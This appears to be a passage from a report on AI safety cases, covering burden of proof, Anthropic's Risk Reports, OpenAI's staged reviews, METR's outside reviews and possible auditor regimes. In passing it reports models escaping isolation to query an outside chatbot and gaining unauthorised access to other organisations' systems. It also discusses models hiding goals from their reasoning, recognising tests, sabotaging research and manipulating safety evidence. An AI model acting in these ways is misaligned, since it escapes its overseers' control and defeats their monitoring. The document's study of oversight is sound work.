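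The last row of the table matters because a company can easily keep relying on a result after the facts have changed. If someone gives the model internet access in the third month, this safety case lapses, and the model has to stop editing until the company has a new one.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is ambiguous, the decision can depend on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the company tolerates a risk of 1 in 1,000 and estimates the risk at between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200. If critics have to show that the model is too dangerous, they fail because the risk may be only 1 in 5,000, and the engineers can use the model. If the company has to show that the model is safe enough, it fails because the risk may be as high as 1 in 200, and the engineers cannot use it.

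A company that must prove safety also has a reason to pay for better tests. It could test its monitors on flaws designed to slip past them, and if they missed only 5% of those, the 1 in 200 estimate would fall to 1 in 2,000. It would still have to address the 1 in 500 estimate for a model that recognises tests. If critics bear the burden of proof instead, the company gains from leaving such questions open, and the critics usually can't run the tests themselves.

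Nobody can prove that a harm will never happen. If developers had to do so, they could never release anything, much as under the strong precautionary principle. A workable rule must therefore accept less than proof, and somebody must decide how much evidence is enough.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the standard at a "strong argument". For example, if AI systems could plausibly sabotage their work in sensitive settings, the developer should make a strong argument that the systems will not do so in a way that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. While the danger is only just plausible, the argument can be simple and rely on what the models cannot do. Later it will probably need evidence about monitoring, access limits and the models' tendency to deceive.

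That puts the burden of arguing for safety on the developer, but only as a recommendation for the whole industry. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay its own work until it has such an argument. When the industry is creating a high risk, Anthropic may still go ahead on the grounds that its own models add relatively little to that risk. If that reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, must approve.

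### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic makes its arguments in Risk Reports, which it promises to publish every three to six months. Each report describes how Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe, the evidence about what the models can and tend to do, and the safeguards in place. It then estimates the remaining risk and explains why the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate.

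The August 2026 report is 186 pages long. Its section on misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developer did not intend, is structured as a safety case. Anthropic makes eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and that expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

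Anthropic counted ambiguous evidence against itself when it raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", since it noted that the evidence could still plausibly support the lower rating. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company also retroactively worsened an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons because of the eleven-month gap in its classifiers. Nobody noticed the gap during those eleven months, and listing the conditions that would void a safety case is little help if they can go undetected for that long.

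### OpenAI's safety cases and staged reviews

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called on developers to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star". It doubts that anyone can yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models develop complex new behaviour at each level of capability.

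OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company handles a model from training to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes three stages and says a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

OpenAI's argument that a model is safe changes as the model moves from research to internal use to public release. During research, the company relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent harm. Once staff use the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages, so OpenAI can rely less on isolation. Before allowing this use, it tests how the model behaves and how easily people can monitor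 it. After public release, the company must also defend against users who want to cause harm. Before releasing its most capable models, it also has outsiders test them.

An incident on 20 September shows why each step of a safety argument needs its own evidence. A research model used a flaw in its isolated environment to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. A safety case that assumed both quick detection and a quick stop would have been wrong about the stop. OpenAI now has a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

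The company that writes these arguments also judges them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company's leaders to reject the advice of its internal Safety Advisory Group, though a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

None of the laws described earlier requires a regulator to accept a safety case before a developer releases a model. The EU Code comes closest, because it requires developers to send a report to the AI Office. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out a single process to meet both the EU's rules and California's. It covers released models, but covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

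### What METR's reviews found

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that Anthropic's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. The argument for Claude Opus 4 rested on three claims: the model was unreliable at very complex tasks, couldn't reliably cover its tracks during complex tasks, and was unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals. The report applied these claims to nine ways the model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of later models or copying itself out of the company.

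METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on the public version of the report, unredacted drafts, a critique by an internal Anthropic team and some unpublished test data. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant ability. It wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but managed only one interview before publication. It also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power that went into the newer model.

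As part of the checklist, METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to leave out signs of bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

METR agreed that the risk was low but recorded nine minor disagreements and three significant ones. It defined a significant disagreement as one that adds real uncertainty about a claim without changing the main conclusion. One was that a model might hide dangerous goals without writing about them in its reasoning, and another was that evaluation awareness might have distorted the tests of its behaviour more than Anthropic accounted for. METR also found that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research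 or poisoning training data. An earlier draft of the review had listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and Anthropic had since addressed many of them.

The next report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but objected to the reasoning in several places. METR had found minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. It also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A safety argument used to decide on a release could not draw on such evidence, because it would not exist yet.

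In May 2026, METR also accepted Anthropic's conclusion on automated research, but found that the company's report did not adequately support it. A reader who looked only at whether METR agreed would overestimate the strength of these arguments.

The review of the August 2026 report's misalignment section was more limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Reviewers who rely only on a report can find gaps in its reasoning but cannot tell whether the underlying data are right.

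Preparing for a review can also reveal evidence. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in three incidents. These happened during cybersecurity tests that were connected to the internet by mistake. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), its staff discovered in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

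### How far to trust the arguments

There is no agreed standard for a good safety case. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be "very different from another's". METR's reviews are a starting point, because they grade the evidence and the reasoning behind each claim separately. METR also suggested that authors identify which evidence would change their conclusion if it proved wrong. A regulator could require this even without a general definition of a strong argument, and reviewers would then know where to look first.

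Authors may also favour the conclusion they need. A company usually writes its safety case after it has paid for the model, and Anthropic's mistaken answer about training pressure was in its own favour. Anthropic promises to investigate the case for risk as well as the case for safety, and to share unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, who can raise concerns. A regulator could go further and have a second team, with the same access to evidence, write the best argument that the model is dangerous.

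AI systems may soon write much of the safety argument. Anthropic warns that these systems could manipulate the evidence about their own safety. It would demand a very high standard of proof once they do much of the research behind risk assessments. Its August report already includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Such a review may catch errors, but it can't count as independent.

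Reviewers may depend on the company they review. METR worked without pay when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, and it had ten business days of access. METR (2026) disclosed that it drafted the published summary, that Anthropic could then edit it, and that METR approved the final text. METR's terms have since improved, as the acceleration dispute showed, but a developer that dislikes one review can still offer less access for the next.

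Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. It also rules out teams whose success depends entirely on continuing to work with Anthropic and similar companies. That condition is hard to meet in a small field where even unpaid reviewers need access to do their work. Reviewing several companies at once helps a little. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside AI companies, so no single company controlled METR's access to the whole industry.

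The policy also requires outside review only in limited cases. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can require a review, though that review may be private. Otherwise, review is compulsory only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the report's redactions prevent readers from judging its conclusions for themselves. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. In November 2026 the company said it had met that threshold, but on the basis of future models, so it isn't clear that any current model triggers the requirement.

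OpenAI began its own pilot on 16 November with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists OpenAI's rules for secure work on its premises, conversations with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. These rules address many of the right problems, but OpenAI still runs the programme. Christiano now sits on the board committee that oversees OpenAI's safety decisions, but he doesn't ask the public to rely on his inside access. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the world should judge all AI developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results".

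A safety argument can leave out a harm nobody raised, and this weakness is the hardest to fix. One of the eight claims in Anthropic's August report is that its threat modelling is sufficient, meaning roughly that the report considers the dangers that matter. No test can establish that. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began using a model built for long tasks, it failed in ways that existing evaluations had not captured. The company paused access and built new tests from the failures. Before that, early in 2026, OpenAI could have argued that the model was safe because it had passed every existing evaluation.

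Outside reviewers can identify some of the dangers that a company misses. METR pointed out that Anthropic's 2025 report concentrated on whether a model could sabotage experiments and paid too little attention to whether it could steer researchers towards the wrong ones. But reviewers may overlook the same dangers as the company, and they can't discuss what it hides from them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found the August report reassuring on balance, assuming Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it", because it disclosed so many problems that the company could have kept quiet.

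### Accredited auditors and public reviewers

Anthropic and OpenAI both want institutions that could take over some of the work of assessing safety. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. Until such a system exists, auditors and standards bodies might enforce high standards through voluntary schemes. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* concentrates on evidence. It asks governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can test models before release and support independent assessments.

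The table compares the present arrangement with two ways of replacing it.

| | Evaluator invited by the developer | Accredited auditor | Public reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of access | An agreement with the developer | A legal duty, if lawmakers create one | Legal powers |
| Likely source of money | Donors or the developer | Fees from developers | Taxes or a levy |
| Power to stop a release | None | Only if the law requires the auditor's approval | Only if the law grants it |
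| Main weakness | The developer can end the arrangement | Auditors may compete for clients by being lenient | Too few experts, and pressure from politicians |

Accreditation could guarantee that auditors are competent, but it wouldn't make them independent if each developer could choose and pay its own auditor. A regulator could address this by collecting the fees and assigning the auditors. It would also need a standard to accredit them against, and at present an auditor could confirm little beyond whether a safety case contains all its parts.

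A public reviewer has a better claim to decide how much risk the public should bear, and it can see commercial secrets without publishing them. It is also the only one of the three that could easily use classified information about attackers. Its weakness is a shortage of staff; the EU's evaluation unit, for example, has 36 people. Auditors could check the data and tests while public officials decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

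Either system would have to be selective. METR's first sabotage review took about ten weeks and covered the argument for two similar models. Anthropic suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so reviewers wouldn't have to start again with every release. Reviewers can also examine a developer's methods without repeating its experiments. OpenAI trained an open-weight model to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a criminal could do with it. This took so many resources that OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead of running similar tests themselves.
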